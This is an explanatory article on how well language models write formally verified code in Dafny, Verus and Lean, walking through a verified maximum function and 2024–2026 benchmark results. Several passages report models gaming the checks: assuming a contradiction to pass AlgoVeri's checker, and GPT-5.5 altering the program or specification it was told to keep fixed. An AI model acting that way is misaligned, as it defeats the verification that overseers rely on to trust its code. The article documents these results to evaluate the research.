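# Can language models write formally verified and type-safe code reliably enough for AI safety?

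## What must a model write for code to be safe by construction?

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement. A person writes the requirement in a precise notation, and a separate program, the checker, accepts or rejects the code before it runs. Type systems provide a more limited check. The compiler of a type-safe language rejects programs that could perform certain forbidden operations, such as reading memory the program has already released. Code is "safe by construction" if it cannot run without first passing such a check.

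A test, by contrast, checks a program only on the inputs that somebody chose. A security flaw in Bash, a Unix command shell, went undiscovered for 25 years, as Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues note in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025). A proof covers every input that the requirement allows, but verification takes much more human work than programming, and only a tiny fraction of software has been verified.

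Language models could reduce that burden, because a model can write both the program and its proof. The checker applies the same rules whether a person or a model wrote the proof. This matters for AI safety because people who cannot read all the code a model produces could rely on the checker instead, provided they understand the requirement it enforces.

### The parts of a verified program

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ALGOVERI*, a benchmark of 77 textbook algorithms, treat a verified program as a triple:

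- The specification states what the program must do. It contains the function's signature (its name and the types of its inputs and output), a precondition that must hold when other code calls the function, and a postcondition that must hold when the function returns.
- The implementation is the code that runs.
- The proof is whatever else the checker needs in order to confirm that the implementation meets the specification. It has no effect on the running program.

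A small example shows all of them: a function that returns the largest element of a non-empty sequence of integers. It is a standard exercise. Filliâtre, in *Find the maximal element in an array*, solved a version that had been Challenge 1 at a 2011 verification competition, and the beginner's guide to Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, sets another version as homework. One Dafny solution is:

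```dafny
method Largest(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures m in s
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |s| ==> s[k] <= m
{
  m := s[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |s|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |s|
    invariant m in s
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> s[k] <= m
  {
    if s[i] > m { m := s[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The first four lines are the specification. The `requires` line is the precondition that the sequence has at least one element, since an empty sequence has no largest element. The two `ensures` lines are the postconditions that the result `m` occurs in the sequence and that no element exceeds it. The three `invariant` lines are the proof, and the remaining lines are the implementation.

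Both postconditions are necessary. Without the first, a function that returned the true maximum plus one would pass, and without the second, a function that always returned `s[0]` would pass. Together they leave exactly one possible answer. The file *maximum.dfy* in Debian's Dafny source package contains nearly the same program, along with a lemma stating that the answer is unique, which Dafny proves automatically. The comment at the top of the file mislabels the two postconditions as "preconditions", an error Dafny does not catch because it does not check comments.

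### What the verifier checks

Dafny does not run the method to verify it. It translates the annotated program into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides many logical and arithmetic formulas. The solver here is Z3. For `Largest` the formulas amount to five claims:

1. Every access to the sequence is within bounds. `s[0]` exists because of the precondition, and `s[i]` exists because the loop body runs only while `i` is less than the length.
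2. The invariants hold when execution first reaches the loop. At that point `i` is 1, `m` is `s[0]`, and the only element so far is no larger than itself.
3. One pass through the loop preserves the invariants. The verifier assumes nothing about `i` and `m` except the invariants and the loop condition. If `s[i]` is larger than `m`, the new `m` is an element of the sequence and exceeds everything that the old one did. If not, `m` stays as it was and `s[i]` is no larger.
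4. The invariants give the postconditions once the loop ends. The loop stops when `i` is at least the length, the first invariant says that `i` is at most the length, so the two are equal and the third invariant covers the whole sequence.
5. The loop ends. The distance from `i` to the length shrinks by one on each pass and cannot fall below zero. Dafny guesses this quantity for simple loops. For harder ones the author has to supply it.

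The third claim is an induction that does not depend on the number of passes, so it holds for sequences of any length.

A loop invariant is a condition that holds before and after every pass, and choosing it is the hard part of this proof. After the loop, Dafny can use only the facts that the loop condition has failed and the invariants hold. If the author deletes the third invariant, Dafny rejects the method, even though the code that would run is unchanged and still correct. The University of Washington's *01 practice*, a set of course notes on building such a verifier, says that software can apply the proof rules mechanically, while the engineer supplies the invariant.

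The right invariant depends on the implementation, not just the specification. Filliâtre's solution, for the verifier Why3, starts an index at each end of the array and moves the two towards each other until they meet. Its invariant covers the elements outside the two indices, while the one above covers the elements before `i`. A model that remembers an invariant from one program therefore cannot simply reuse it in another that computes the same thing.

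A verifier can reject correct code. Dafny's guide gives two main causes of an error: the code and the specification disagree, or the tool could not prove something that is true. Telling them apart can be difficult. Zhao and colleagues write that a solver may run forever or return "unknown" on formulas outside the classes it can decide. This rarely happens with exercises of this size. In Toccata's *Minimum and maximum of an array of integers*, a gallery entry for a similar program in Why3, solvers settled most of the separate claims in a few hundredths of a second or less.

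### The same task in Verus and Lean

Verus is a verifier for Rust, a language that programmers use for operating systems and other low-level software. It also uses `requires`, `ensures` and `invariant` clauses and checks them with Z3, but the author has to write more and can make more mistakes.

One reason is that Dafny's integers have no upper limit, while those in a running Rust program have a fixed width, and Verus requires a proof that no calculation overflows. In the Verus guide, a function that adds an 8-bit number to itself fails verification until the author adds a precondition that keeps the input small. In `Largest`, the only arithmetic is `i + 1`, which cannot overflow because `i` is below the length. Specifications use unlimited mathematical integers, which cannot appear in compiled code, so the author has to convert between the two kinds wherever a machine index is used with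 a mathematical sequence. Fixed widths also change which wrong programs satisfy a careless specification. With only the second postcondition, a function on 32-bit integers could return the largest 32-bit integer every time and pass verification.

The other reason is Rust itself. The function borrows the sequence from its caller, and the code has to satisfy the borrow checker, the part of the Rust compiler that enforces which code may read or change a piece of memory, and when. Verus' *vstd* (2026), which supplies specifications for Rust's standard types, adds its own conditions, such as the precondition that the index be less than the length when code reads a vector element.

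Lean is a proof assistant, a system in which the author supplies the proof steps and a small trusted program checks them. Its library module *Init.Data.Array.MinMax* already defines the largest-element function as `Array.max`, which takes an array and a proof that the array is not empty. Because the precondition is an input, a caller without that proof cannot write a valid call. The same file contains a theorem, `max_eq_iff`, that the maximum equals a given value exactly when the value is in the array and no element exceeds it. These are the same two postconditions as in Dafny, so a model that knows these names and may use them has almost nothing left to do.

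A model that must write the loop itself has more work to do. Lean's tutorial *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen* shows one way to verify a loop, using a function that sums an array. The proof writer states the invariant, and a command called `mvcgen` splits the problem into separate goals: the invariant holds at the start, each step preserves it, and it implies the result at the end. These goals are close to claims 2 to 4 in Dafny's list. The tutorial also shows a traditional proof by induction over the list, which requires first proving that the loop behaves correctly from any starting total, not just zero. No syntax error will show that this generalization is needed. A proof about the largest element needs it too, with an arbitrary starting maximum.

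Commands such as `mvcgen` are tactics, which either close the current goal or transform it into simpler ones. Lean has powerful tactics, and one of them finishes the array sum proof once the invariant is in place. But the author still has to direct a Lean proof one goal at a time and know which tactic or theorem applies next, whereas in Dafny or Verus the author annotates the program and the solver either finds the proof or fails.

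The second difference is what a user must trust. Dafny relies on its solver being right, and Zhao and colleagues point out that solvers such as Z3 are very large programs with a known history of bugs. In Lean, every tactic produces a proof object that a minimal program called the kernel checks, so a bug in a tactic cannot make the system unsound, according to the Lean reference manual. Rocq (formerly Coq) separates its tactics from its kernel in the same way. A kernel is also small enough to reimplement. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* presents a second complete checker for Lean, which runs 20% to 50% slower than the original and can re-check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

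### What the languages guarantee and what they demand

The languages in this field form a rough order, from those that ask little of the author to those that ask a great deal.

Rust's type system tracks ownership and borrowing, so code can handle memory safely without a garbage collector (a background process that reclaims unused memory). With Rust alone, a model has to write types and code that follows the ownership rules, but no proofs. *Verus* (Lattuada, Hance et al., 2023) distinguishes this type safety from functional correctness, which needs additional verification. For example, the Rust compiler will accept a function named `largest` that returns the smallest element.

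Some languages have effect types, which record what code may do besides return a value, such as write a file or use the network. Some languages get a similar result with capabilities, which are values that code must hold to perform an action. With effect types, the type of a function meant to return the largest element would show that it does nothing except compute, but the function could still return the wrong number.

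Dafny, Verus and F* can guarantee that code meets its specification for every input the specification allows, and they also rule out run-time errors such as out-of-bounds indexing. F* belongs partly to the previous group because its types also track effects. All three require a specification and invariants, and some also require lemmas when the solver cannot finish a proof. For example, solvers usually cannot do induction unaided, so in Verus the author writes a recursive function whose postcondition is the induction hypothesis.

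Lean and Rocq can express nearly any property that a mathematician can state, and both rely on a kernel to check proofs. They require a complete proof, so the author must fill in every step that the tactics do not find.

A more demanding tool does not always make code safer, however. With solver-based verifiers and proof assistants, somebody has to write the requirement for each program, and the guarantee is only as good as that requirement. For example, a Dafny method with no `ensures` clause passes verification without any guarantee about its result. By contrast, Rust's designers wrote its memory rules, which apply to all ordinary Rust code, so neither a programmer nor a model can state them too weakly, although the `unsafe` keyword lets code bypass some of them.

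### Which parts a test leaves to the model

A benchmark score means little until one knows which parts of the program the model received and which it had to write.

| Test | The model receives | The model writes |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python) | description | implementation, which unit tests then judge |
| DafnyBench | specification and implementation | proof annotations |
| The vericoding benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues | specification, sometimes a description | implementation and proof |
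| AlgoVeri | specification and description | implementation and proof |
| CLEVER and VERINA (Lean) | description | specification, implementation and, after that, proof |
| VerifyThisBench | description | specification, implementation and proof together |

The largest-element task illustrates the gap. The copy of DafnyBench on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, includes it as `FindMax`, a method that returns the position of the largest element. Each entry pairs the full program with a version without its hints, and the model must put working hints back. For `Largest`, the model would have to write the three `invariant` lines. In vericoding, a model generates a program and a machine-checked proof that the program meets a given formal specification, so here it would start from the first four lines and write all the rest. In VerifyThisBench, it would start from a description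 in English.

Bursuc and colleagues built part of their benchmark by taking DafnyBench programs and deleting the implementations and proofs. The same source program can therefore be far harder in one benchmark than in the other. Unlike in DafnyBench, the model can change the implementation to make the proof easier. AlgoVeri limits this freedom by naming the algorithm the program must use. Bubble sort and merge sort satisfy the same sorting specification, so after the checker accepts a program, a language model judges whether it uses the named algorithm.

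Tests must also block commands that switch checking off. In Verus, `assume(false)` lets a user "prove" that two plus two is five, and in Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Bursuc and colleagues scan each answer for such patterns before counting it. Zhao and colleagues stress that a correct program also fails if it lacks an acceptable proof, so a low score on these benchmarks does not mean that the model's code was wrong.

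### Four skills behind "fluency"

People speak of a model being fluent in Dafny or Lean as though that were one ability. It is more useful to separate four.

The model must write legal syntax. In `Largest`, this includes using `:=` for assignment, putting the invariants in the right place and, in Verus, converting between integer types.

The model must know the library. Remembering `Array.max` and `max_eq_iff` saves a Lean author a page of work, while inventing a plausible theorem name causes an error. Libraries also change between versions, so what a model learned in training can become outdated.

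The model must find the proof, including the loop invariants, the more general claims for induction, and the extra assertions a solver needs when it stalls. More practice with syntax does not teach it to find these.

And it must state the right specification. For the largest element this means thinking of both postconditions, and of the empty sequence.

Error messages help distinguish failures in the first three skills. Zhao and colleagues sorted a model's failures into syntax errors, type errors and failed verification, with a further category in Lean for references to theorems that do not exist. These categories don't match the skills exactly, because a type error can come from a slip in notation or from a misremembered library function. Failures in the fourth skill produce no such message, because a checker compares the program with the specification it receives and may report no error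 if that specification is wrong. Measuring this skill requires an outside reference, such as an expert's review or a comparison with a trusted specification, which Zhao and colleagues say CLEVER uses. DafnyBench and the two vericoding benchmarks supply the specification, so their scores don't measure whether a model could have written it.

### Counting successes: pass@k

Models give different answers to the same prompt on different attempts, so researchers usually report a success rate over several. The common measure is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. A researcher draws n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that the checker accepts. Then:

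pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n all failed. If fewer than k attempts failed, every pick includes a success and the estimate is 1. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over its tasks.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at `Largest` and Dafny accepts two. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five of the attempts, and C(8, 5) = 56 of these contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The single-attempt rate, pass@1, is 2/10, or 0.2. Both figures come from the same ten attempts, so a reported pass rate is almost useless without its k.

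In ordinary programming, a high pass@5 can be of little practical help because someone still has to work out which of the five programs is correct. With a specification, the checker does this automatically, so a user can run five attempts and keep whichever one passes, though this takes more computing time.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but many published results come from repair loops, in which the model submits code, receives the checker's errors, revises and submits again, so each try depends on the one before. For most tasks, Bursuc and colleagues gave each model up to five tries in such a loop, so their figures are success rates after up to five rounds, not pass@5. Zhao and colleagues write their budgets as products, where 1×15 is one chain of fifteen repair rounds and 10×15 is ten such chains. A success at 1×15 may therefore have taken many rounds of checker feedback,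 even though the notation can look like a single attempt.

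## How did models score on verified-code benchmarks up to early 2026?

Researchers released six benchmarks of verified code between June 2024 and February 2026, and models scored from under 1% to 96% on them. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the model had to write, which language it wrote in, and how the researchers counted a success.

### June 2024: restoring missing hints in Dafny

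*DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) contains 782 Dafny programs that already verified, about 53,000 lines in total. Most came from a set of roughly 15,000 GitHub files, from which the researchers removed duplicates and files that failed to verify or had no postconditions or no hints. The rest came from two smaller collections, one of textbook programs and one of translated Python exercises.

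The model received a program whose `assert` and `invariant` hints had been removed, with no markers showing where they had been. It had to return the program with working hints. An answer counted if Dafny verified it, the preconditions and postconditions were unchanged, and the model had not used a command that turns off checking. Each model had up to ten attempts and saw Dafny's error message after each failure.

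Claude 3 Opus did best with 67.8%, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo (59.8%), GPT-4o (59.3%) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (44.0%). As a baseline, Dafny's solver verified 26.9% of the programs without hints. CodeLlama-7b, a small open model, scored 28.0%, so it added almost nothing. If Claude 3 Opus's successes include all the programs that needed no hints, it solved about 56% of the rest.

The best models succeeded on about 54% of programs on the first attempt and levelled off near 65% by the fifth. Success fell as programs grew longer and more hint text was missing. Loughridge and colleagues warn that the models' training data may have included the GitHub programs and their hints.

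### May 2025: from a description to a proof in Lean

DafnyBench tests only part of the work of writing verified code, since a person has already written the specification and the code. Two Lean benchmarks from May 2025 start from an English description.

Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, took 161 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and wrote a Lean specification for each by hand. This took an average of 25 minutes per problem, plus 15 minutes for review. The model then had to complete four steps:

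1. Write a Lean specification from the description.
2. Prove that this specification is equivalent to the reference specification, which it had not seen while writing its own.
3. Write an implementation.
4. Prove that the implementation meets the reference specification.

A problem counted as solved only if Lean accepted both proofs within 600 seconds, during which the model could retry each step. The paper calls this measure "pass@k-seconds", where k is the time limit rather than pass@k's number of attempts.

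The reference specifications are logical statements that Lean cannot run. Thakur and colleagues chose this form because a model can copy a runnable specification into its implementation. One problem is to decide whether a list is a palindrome whose sum is at most a given number. GPT-4o copied the specification when it was a single runnable condition, and proved in a few lines that the implementation matched it. When the same condition was written as four implications, GPT-4o still wrote an implementation, but its proof failed.

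No approach solved more than one of the 161 problems, and several models solved only the addition of two integers. Even that problem's reference specification expressed the addition indirectly, requiring that the result minus both inputs equal zero.

Models failed mostly at the proofs. With a few examples in its prompt, Claude 3.7 wrote specifications that compiled for 140 problems but proved only one of them equivalent to the reference. It wrote implementations that compiled and passed example tests for 105 problems but proved only three of them correct. With COPRA, an agent that searches for Lean proofs, it proved 14 implementations correct but only two specifications equivalent. Models rarely proved both the specification and the implementation for the same problem, so the combined score stayed near zero.

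In *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) scored the skills separately. They translated 108 of the 189 Lean tasks from Dafny collections and adapted the other 81 from students' work in a course on theorem proving. They ran each model's code against tests and used Lean to check its proofs. For the proof task, the model received correct code and a correct specification.

Judging a specification needs more care. Ye and colleagues compare it with a reference in both directions:

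- A postcondition is sound if, for valid inputs, it accepts only outputs that the reference accepts. It is complete if it accepts all of those outputs.
- A precondition is sound if it admits every input that the reference admits. It is complete if it admits no others.

For the `Largest` method from the previous section, a postcondition stating only that no element exceeds the result is complete but unsound, because it also accepts numbers that are too big. A precondition requiring at least two elements is unsound because it excludes a valid input. Ye and colleagues first tried to decide each comparison with a proof, and used test cases when the prover failed.

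OpenAI's o3 led with correct code on 72.6% of tasks, a sound and complete specification on 52.3%, and a valid proof on 4.9%, with one attempt at each. Starting from the description alone, it got both code and specification right on 41.2% of tasks. Also requiring a proof against the reference specification cut this to 3.2%, which the smaller o4-mini matched. Goedel Prover V2, a model trained specifically for Lean proofs, reached 11.2% on the proof task in one attempt. The best proof rate after 64 rounds of revision was 20.1%.

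Models succeeded on about half of VERINA's specification tasks and almost none of CLEVER's. Most of that gap probably comes from the scoring. CLEVER required a formal proof of equivalence, so a correct specification still failed if the model could not complete the proof. VERINA could accept the same specification based on tests.

### VeriBench: when compiling is the hurdle

Miranda, Zhou and colleagues presented *VeriBench* at a 2025 workshop. Models received a Python function or its documentation and had to write a complete Lean file with an implementation, unit tests, correctness theorems and proofs. The benchmark had 113 tasks, including 51 from HumanEval and 11 on computer security.

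The headline scores are the percentage of files that compiled. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 12.5%. None of LLaMA-70B's HumanEval programs compiled, even after 50 attempts with feedback, while an agent that optimized its own procedure scored nearly 90%.

The same generation of Claude had produced compiling specifications for 87% of CLEVER's problems, but there the model wrote one piece at a time and could retry until Lean accepted it. A VeriBench file contains many pieces, and a single invented library name stops the whole file from compiling.

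Compiling is also weak evidence of correctness, because Lean compiles a file even if `sorry` stands in for every proof. The 2026 edition of *VeriBench*, from Stanford Trustworthy AI Research, has 884 tasks and also scores the content of the theorems. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 produced files that compiled on every task, but their theorems covered only about 10% of what the reference theorems state, as estimated by a language model judge. In a baseline run of Sonnet 4.6, only 31% of the files compiled, but coverage was about the same. The agent's revisions fixed the Lean errors without making the theorems more complete.

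### September 2025: 12,504 specifications in three languages

Bursuc and colleagues released a much larger benchmark, with 3,029 specifications in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They drew on earlier benchmarks, Python exercises and the documentation of NumPy, a numerical library, and used language models to translate specifications between languages. After discarding tasks that didn't compile or failed quality checks, they kept 10,868 for their experiments.

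Each model received a formal specification, with no English description, and had to write the implementation and proof. A solution counted if the checker accepted it and it contained no forbidden shortcuts. Models had five tries, or ten for a small set of tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers.

Bursuc and colleagues summarize the results as 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These are pooled figures, which count a task as solved if at least one of nine models solved it. The best individual models scored much lower:

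| September 2025 | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The Lean column leaves out 4,006 tasks from a collection called FVAPPS. Bursuc and colleagues report these tasks separately because the specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of the FVAPPS tasks.

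A user could run all nine models and keep whichever answer passed, as with repeated attempts, but the pooled figure does not measure what any one model can do.

The best-known number from this work comes from Bursuc and colleagues' rerun of the original DafnyBench, with its original prompts and ten attempts. They reported that success had risen from 68% to 96% in little more than a year, but the 96% again pools several models. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89.2%, which is the figure to compare with Claude 3 Opus's 67.8%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis by a contributor to the rerun, gives the same three figures and attributes the rise to better models, since the tasks and scoring had not changed.

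That explanation is reasonable but incomplete. The GitHub programs in DafnyBench had been public since 2023 at the latest, so newer models had more opportunity to learn them. The ranking was also affected by a limit of 8,196 tokens (the units of text that a model produces) per answer. An attempt that kept exceeding the limit counted as a failure, and Bursuc and colleagues attribute GPT-5's comparatively low score of 72.0% to this.

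Models succeeded less often as their solutions grew longer, but the length of the specification predicted little, since a short statement can need a long proof. Adding English descriptions to the tasks from VERINA did not significantly improve scores, which suggests that the difficulty was not in understanding what the program was for.

The Lean part of this benchmark reuses CLEVER's problems but supplies the specification. The nine models together solved 13 of 161 problems (8.1%). Claude 3.7 with COPRA had proved 14 implementations in May. Newer models with five attempts therefore did no better than an older one with a proof-search tool, so a low score from this period may reflect the tools as much as the model.

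### Why the three language figures cannot be compared

The 82%, 44% and 27% scores come from different tests, so they don't show that models were three times as good at Dafny as at Lean.

These scores depend heavily on the mix of tasks. About a quarter of the Lean tasks come from a set based on NumPy and written for `mvcgen`, the command for verifying loops described in the previous section. `mvcgen` was then so new that models had seen few examples of it, and all nine models together solved only 7.6% of the set. Without those tasks, the pooled Lean score would be about 33%. Without its translated version of the set, Verus would score about 40%, so the gap between the two languages would shrink from 17 points to 7.

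Tasks with the same name can have specifications that differ in strictness. Zhao and colleagues give the example of the longest increasing subsequence, where a program must find the length of the longest run of rising values that can be left after deleting elements from a list. The Dafny and Verus specifications in the September benchmark require only that the answer lie between zero and the length of the list, so a program that always returns zero passes. The Lean specification requires the correct answer.

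Translation caused some of these mismatches. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, they judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), a later study of Lean, used only three of the benchmark's Lean collections. It left out the others because language models had generated or translated their specifications, or because some came from GitHub.

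The order of the languages may still be right. On 172 tasks written for Verus and translated into Dafny and Lean, the nine models together solved 96% in Dafny, 78% in Verus and 44% in Lean. The size of the gaps is much less certain, because Bursuc and colleagues used a language model to check each translation against its source, and that check missed some poor translations.

### February 2026: the same 77 algorithms in each language

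Zhao and colleagues designed AlgoVeri to remove this problem. Experts in formal methods wrote the specifications for its 77 algorithms by hand, and made each specification mean the same thing in Dafny, Verus and Lean. For the longest increasing subsequence, for example, all three versions require that a valid subsequence of the returned length exists and that no valid subsequence is longer.

For some of the hardest tasks, the researchers also used Lean to check the specification. They proved that each clause could be satisfied and that dropping any clause would make the specification accept incorrect programs. For example, a sorting specification that didn't require the output to have the same elements as the input would accept a program that returned any sorted list.

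The algorithms, which include heaps, red-black trees, shortest paths, maximum flow and Gaussian elimination, are harder than typical benchmark exercises. A red-black tree is a search tree that stays balanced by colouring and rearranging its nodes, and every path down from a node must contain the same number of black nodes. It is fairly easy to prove that one rearrangement keeps the elements in order, but much harder to prove that an insertion keeps the whole tree balanced, because the proof has to cover every path at once.

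The model received a description and the formal specification, and had to write the implementation and proof. Solutions that passed the checker then went to the language-model judge described in the previous section, which also looked for forbidden shortcuts. Zhao and colleagues call this step the semantic filter. Gemini-3 Flash had 15 rounds of repair and GPT-5.3 Codex had 8. With 77 tasks, each percentage corresponds to a whole number of algorithms:

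| AlgoVeri, early 2026 | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash, accepted by the checker | 55.8% (43) | 26.0% (20) | 9.1% (7) |
| Gemini-3 Flash, after the semantic filter | 40.3% (31) | 24.7% (19) | 7.8% (6) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, accepted by the checker | 49.4% (38) | 14.3% (11) | 23.4% (18) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, after the semantic filter | 42.9% (33) | 11.7% (9) | 11.7% (9) |

The filter removed 12 of Gemini's 43 Dafny solutions and 9 of Codex's 18 Lean solutions. Zhao and colleagues found that the models had cheated in some of these, for example by assuming a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. In the others, the models had used a simpler algorithm, such as a version of union-find (a structure that tracks which items belong to the same group) without the shortcut that makes it fast.

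A cheating answer proves nothing, but a simpler algorithm still returns correct results for every valid input, so a user who does not care about speed could accept it. For that user, each model's true success rate lies between its two rows.

Both models did best in Dafny, even though the specifications now matched. Of the other models tested, only Devstral-2, an open model, did slightly better in Verus than in Dafny when it had a single chain of repairs. The ranking of Verus and Lean is less consistent. After the filter, Gemini solved three times as many problems in Verus as in Lean, while Codex solved nine in each. Before the filter, Codex had done better in Lean. Some of Lean's difficulty may also come from the benchmark's design. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the specifications aligned could make them unnatural for Lean, where people usually choose definitions that make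 proofs easier.

Zhao and colleagues contrast their results with the earlier 80% in Dafny and 40% in Verus, and conclude that easy tasks had inflated those figures. This overstates the drop, because the earlier figures combined nine models while theirs are for single models. The best single models of September 2025 scored 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean, while newer models scored 42.9%, 24.7% and 11.7% on AlgoVeri. Scores still fell clearly despite the newer models, so the harder algorithms did make a difference. Models did worst on graph algorithms and advanced data structures, solving almost nothing in Verus or Lean.

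### Where the attempts failed

To find out why the languages differ, Zhao and colleagues classified Gemini-3 Flash's errors in each round of repair.

In Dafny, the model made syntax and type errors at first but fixed most of them within a few rounds. The remaining failures were mostly logical errors in the proof, such as an invariant too weak to support the postcondition. The model's success rate nearly tripled over all the rounds.

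In Verus, syntax and type errors persisted through all 15 rounds. The model has to follow both Rust's rules and Verus' own. For example, leaving out one of the integer conversions described earlier makes verification fail even if the argument is sound. Zhao and colleagues also cite the small amount of Verus code available for training.

In Lean, the model often cited lemmas and theorems that do not exist. It also cited real lemmas but could not apply them in a way that completed the proof.

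This analysis explains part of the gap, but it has limits. The researchers counted syntax and type errors ahead of failed proofs, so a Verus file with faulty syntax may also have contained a faulty proof, and fixing the syntax would not necessarily have raised the score to Dafny's level. In Lean, they grouped type mismatches with failed proofs because a Lean proof is itself a typed expression, so the categories are not exactly comparable across languages. The errors also come from one model, and GPT-5.3 Codex, which passed Lean's checker more often than Verus's, may have had different difficulties.

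### How quickly the scores aged

Newer models have overtaken these scores, starting before AlgoVeri appeared. In 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its prover Aristotle had generated proofs for 96.8% of VERINA, according to a post that Zhao and colleagues cite. The best general-purpose model in the original VERINA study had proved 4.9% in one attempt.

About a year after CLEVER's near-zero result, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on the same benchmark. The models ran in agent harnesses, the software that runs a model with tools, manages its context and decides when it stops. They could search Lean's library and inspect the state of a proof, and their time limits differed from those in the original study. The best model solved 59 of the 161 problems by CLEVER's end-to-end criterion, up from one. Sosso and colleagues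 also judged 80 of the reference specifications faulty. On problems where the specifications and other fixed parts were sound, success from description to proof reached 96.2%.

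## Can the newest models prove a program correct when the specification is given?

In May 2026 the best models rarely completed a Verus proof in one attempt, even when they received the specification and a correct program. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved every program in the same benchmark. The two tests differed in several ways, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from better models.

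### Single attempts in Verus, May 2026

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) contains 946 problems from the programming exercise and contest websites LeetCode and Codeforces. Each problem comes with an English description, an expert-reviewed Verus specification, a Rust solution that the website's judge accepts, and a Verus proof. The median solution has 32 lines and the median proof has 83, though the longest proof has 1,226.

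Ten models got one attempt at each task. The prompt contained one worked example, and the models could not see the checker's errors and try again. GPT-5.5 scored highest on all four main tasks:

| The model receives | The model writes | GPT-5.5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| description | Rust code | 92.18% |
| description | specification | 48.31% |
| specification and code | Verus proof | 13.95% |
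| description | specification, code and proof | 5.29% |

On an enlarged version with 1,006 problems, GPT-5.5 did better at code (97.51%) and specifications (57.16%), but its proof score barely changed (13.82%). Syntax errors were the most common type of proof failure, and in 36% of the failed proofs GPT-5.5 had changed the program or the specification, which the task forbids.

The way Xie and colleagues built the benchmark suggests that a single attempt understates what models could already do. GPT-5.5 scored 14%, but an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had already produced proofs for the same benchmark with help. Xie and colleagues wrote the first 91 problems by hand, then used a coding agent running on the older model for the rest. The agent had proof templates, example proofs and Verus' error messages, and an expert stepped in if it had not verified a problem within 20 minutes.

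The researchers discarded any problem that still had no proof after another 20 minutes. In the enlarged version, they discarded 354 of the 1,360 problems they attempted, most often because the proof had to show that a greedy or dynamic-programming algorithm finds the best possible answer. Every remaining problem therefore has a known proof, and some of the hardest candidates are missing.

### How Rust-Prover turns a Rust program into a Lean theorem

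Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues attempted the proof task in October 2026 (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*). They have a commercial interest in the result because they work at Asymptotic, which builds the verifier, Rust-Prover, and uses it on customers' code. Their copy of VeriContest had 1,007 problems, including 61 that the original evaluation left out.

One of the problems, Reverse Integer, shows how the system works. The function takes a signed 32-bit integer and returns it with its digits reversed, or zero if the result does not fit in 32 bits. The program uses two variables, `cur` and `res`. It repeatedly removes the last digit of `cur` and appends it to `res` until `cur` is zero.

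1. **Restate the specification.** Rust-Prover needs the specification in its own notation. For Reverse Integer, the restated version defines the expected answer by recursion on integers of unlimited size:

   - rev(x, a) = a, if x = 0
   - rev(x, a) = 0, if x > 0 and 10a + (x mod 10) > 2³¹ − 1
   - rev(x, a) = rev(⌊x/10⌋, 10a + (x mod 10)), otherwise

The answer is rev(n, 0) for a non-negative input n, and −rev(−n, 0) for a negative one. A conversion program restated 768 of the specifications, and agents running on Opus 5.5 restated the other 239.

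2. **Translate the Rust code into Lean.** Modified versions of two existing tools, Charon and Aeneas, turn the program into Lean functions. A loop becomes a recursive function. Where the Rust code changes an argument in place, the Lean function takes the old value and returns the new one. Every arithmetic operation returns either a number or an error, so an overflow in Rust becomes an error in Lean.

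3. **Derive a theorem.** A Lean command generates the claim that the program, followed by a check of its postcondition, finishes without an error for every permitted input. A wrong answer would fail the check and an overflow would cause an error, so the theorem rules out both. Some problems need several theorems, and the 1,007 problems produced 1,325.

4. **Prove it.** A fixed series of Lean tactics runs first, and an agent takes over whatever remains. The agent has three hours and 40 official checks per theorem, and between checks it can run Lean as often as it likes. It may fill in the proof but cannot touch the program or the theorem.

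5. **Re-check the proof.** The theorem and the generated code must match the originals byte for byte, and the proof may depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which excludes `sorry`. Every accepted proof then goes through Lean again in a fresh copy of the project.

Most of the work in step 4 for Reverse Integer is finding the loop invariant. Opus 5.5 found that `cur` and `res` are never negative and that rev(`cur`, `res`) always equals the final answer. For the input 123, the loop goes through these values:

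| `cur` | `res` | rev(`cur`, `res`) |
|---|---|---|
| 123 | 0 | 321 |
| 12 | 3 | 321 |
| 1 | 32 | 321 |
| 0 | 321 | 321 |

When `cur` reaches zero, rev(0, `res`) equals `res`, so `res` is the answer. If the next digit would push `res` past the 32-bit limit, rev and the program both return zero. Opus 5.5 needed three official checks and about two minutes, and added about 150 lines of Lean. The benchmark's own Verus proof uses nearly the same invariant, but the agent did not receive it.

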